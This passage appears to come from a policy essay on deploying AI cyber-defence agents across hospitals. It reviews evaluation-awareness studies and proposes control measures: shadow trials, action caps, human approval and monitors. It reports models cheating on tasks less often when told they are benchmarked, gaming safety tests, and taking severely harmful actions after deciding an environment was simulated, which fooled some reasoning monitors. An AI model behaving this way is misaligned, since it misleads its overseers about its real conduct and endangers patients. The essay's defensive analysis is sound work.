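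A model that suspects it is being tested won't necessarily act differently. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that in 43% of audit records, Anthropic found signs inside Mythos 5.2 that awareness of a test had shaped one of the model's choices. The figures for three earlier models were 32% to 36%. The post criticizes Anthropic for not saying whether those choices were better or worse as a result.

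A small outside experiment suggests that they may sometimes be better. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes giving Claude Fable 5.2, the more widely available version of the same model, a task on which it could cheat. It cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when told that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The previous version's rate barely changed, from 57% to 53%. The author calls the work very tentative, and it used only one task, but a hospital that saw only the 7% figure would have greatly underestimated how often the model cheated when it wasn't told about the benchmark.

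*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), from OpenAI, found a gap in the other direction. It compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in similar decisions in real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose improved its results, and giving it a false purpose made them worse. A poor test result may therefore partly reflect a model's failure to infer what the testers want.

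Tests are therefore still informative, but a good result is weaker evidence than it looks. Anthropic's pre-release audits did not reveal the misalignment seen in the July incidents. Anthropic has since built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 exercise, in which that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time and two newer models about 30%. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues still recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence, because models also give that excuse when it is false.

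A hospital can avoid part of the problem by testing the AI defender on the hospital's own live alerts. In a shadow trial, the defender receives the same information as it would in service, but a separate program records its commands without carrying them out. The alerts don't reveal the test, although a model might notice that computers it had "isolated" were still sending data. The hospital can then let the defender act on a few computers, where there is no difference for the model to detect because this is real use.

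The length of the trial limits how low an error rate it can establish. If an AI defender makes *n* decisions without a serious error, the hospital can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below roughly 3/*n*. After 3,000 such decisions, that limit is 0.1%, which still allows one serious error a day at 1,000 decisions a day. The calculation is valid only if future alerts resemble past ones, so a quiet month is weak evidence of how the AI defender would behave during a major attack.

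The hospital therefore has to keep monitoring the agent after the trial. AISI says that developers typically use one advanced AI agent to monitor another, but that several of the properties that make this possible are weakening. When Anthropic tested its monitors on records of its own incidents, those that block actions as they happen reliably caught the behaviour. Others, which read a model's reasoning afterwards to look for sabotage and recklessness, missed the Mythos 5 incident because they accepted the model's reasoning that the internet was simulated. A fixed cap on the number of computers an agent may isolate avoids this weakness because it doesn't depend on reasoning.

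### An AI defender for six hospitals

Suppose a region has six hospitals, each with 1,500 office computers and 500 on its wards. The table sets out an arrangement for AI defenders based on the lessons of the earlier failures. The exact limits are examples that each hospital would have to adjust after practising with them.

| Access or limit | Failure it responds to | Cost in speed |
|---|---|---|
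| Reads alerts and logs after a filter has removed passwords | Trivy | Less than a second |
| A model reads hostile material, and a separate program acts | Prompt injection | A few seconds per alert |
| Isolates up to 100 office and 10 ward computers per hospital in an hour, with no more than one on any ward | McAfee, CrowdStrike | None below the limit, about 15 minutes above it |
| Needs two people's approval to wipe a computer or patch a gateway | Stryker | About an hour by day, perhaps until morning at night |
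| Cannot change backups, logs, medical devices or its own permissions | Orion, Amazon | Staff have to act by hand |
| Each new version of the model spends two weeks in a shadow trial | CrowdStrike | Two weeks |
| Three hospitals use one product and three use another | CrowdStrike | Warnings take longer to pass between the groups |

The limit on isolation is the hardest to set. In a hospital with 2,000 computers, ransomware might infect 20 office computers a minute. An AI defender that isolates each one as it becomes infected would reach a limit of 100 in five minutes. If the person on call then took 15 minutes to approve more, the ransomware could infect another 300. Without a limit, the AI defender might save most of those, but a false alarm could lead it to disconnect all 2,000 computers, including every one on the wards.

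The hospital can reduce this harm without removing the limit. If someone is on duty all night and can approve a prepared plan within three minutes, the ransomware infects about 60 more computers instead of 300. Office computers can also have a much higher limit than ward computers, because losing an office overnight rarely endangers anyone. A conventional program outside the model has to enforce the limit, and it should check the agent's permissions before every action. The Australian Signals Directorate's guidance warns that a system which checks permissions only at startup may keep acting on an outdated approval.

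For the manual fallback, staff need a way to disable the agent's account immediately from a computer that the agent cannot isolate. The hospital's ordinary EDR then keeps running with its existing rules, so the computers are not left unprotected. Detection is slower because people have to read the alerts themselves, and the hospital has to keep enough trained staff to do so.

The wards need a fallback that doesn't depend on the IT department. Each could have paper forms for drug orders and one emergency computer with a recent copy of its patients' charts, kept on a separate network where the AI defender can't reach it. If the defender wrongly isolates a nurse's computer, the nurse could then keep working while someone checks the alarm. Paper is slower than a screen, especially for staff who have never practised with it.

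Dividing the hospitals between two products helps if the region can manage for a while with three of the hospitals. The buyers should ask which language model each product contains, because two vendors may have built on the same one. Even if the models differ, Kim and Goel's findings suggest that they will share some mistakes. For a mass isolation, agreement from the conventional EDR would be a better check than a second language model, because the EDR works differently. However, the AI defender would then have to wait for a person whenever it detected an attack that the EDR had missed.

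Tuncdogan proposes a nationally controlled platform that could switch between models from different suppliers. This would protect the hospitals if a supplier raised its prices, changed its rules or lost permission to export its model. But the platform would itself be a component that all six hospitals shared, and switching to a replacement model in a crisis would be safe only if that model had already completed its own shadow trial.

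Because of the trials, the hospitals will also often be using an older model than the attackers. If a supplier releases a new version every eight weeks and each spends two weeks in a trial, the hospitals will be a version behind for a quarter of the time. They could shorten a trial during an attack, as long as the new version keeps the same limits and is at first allowed to isolate only office computers.
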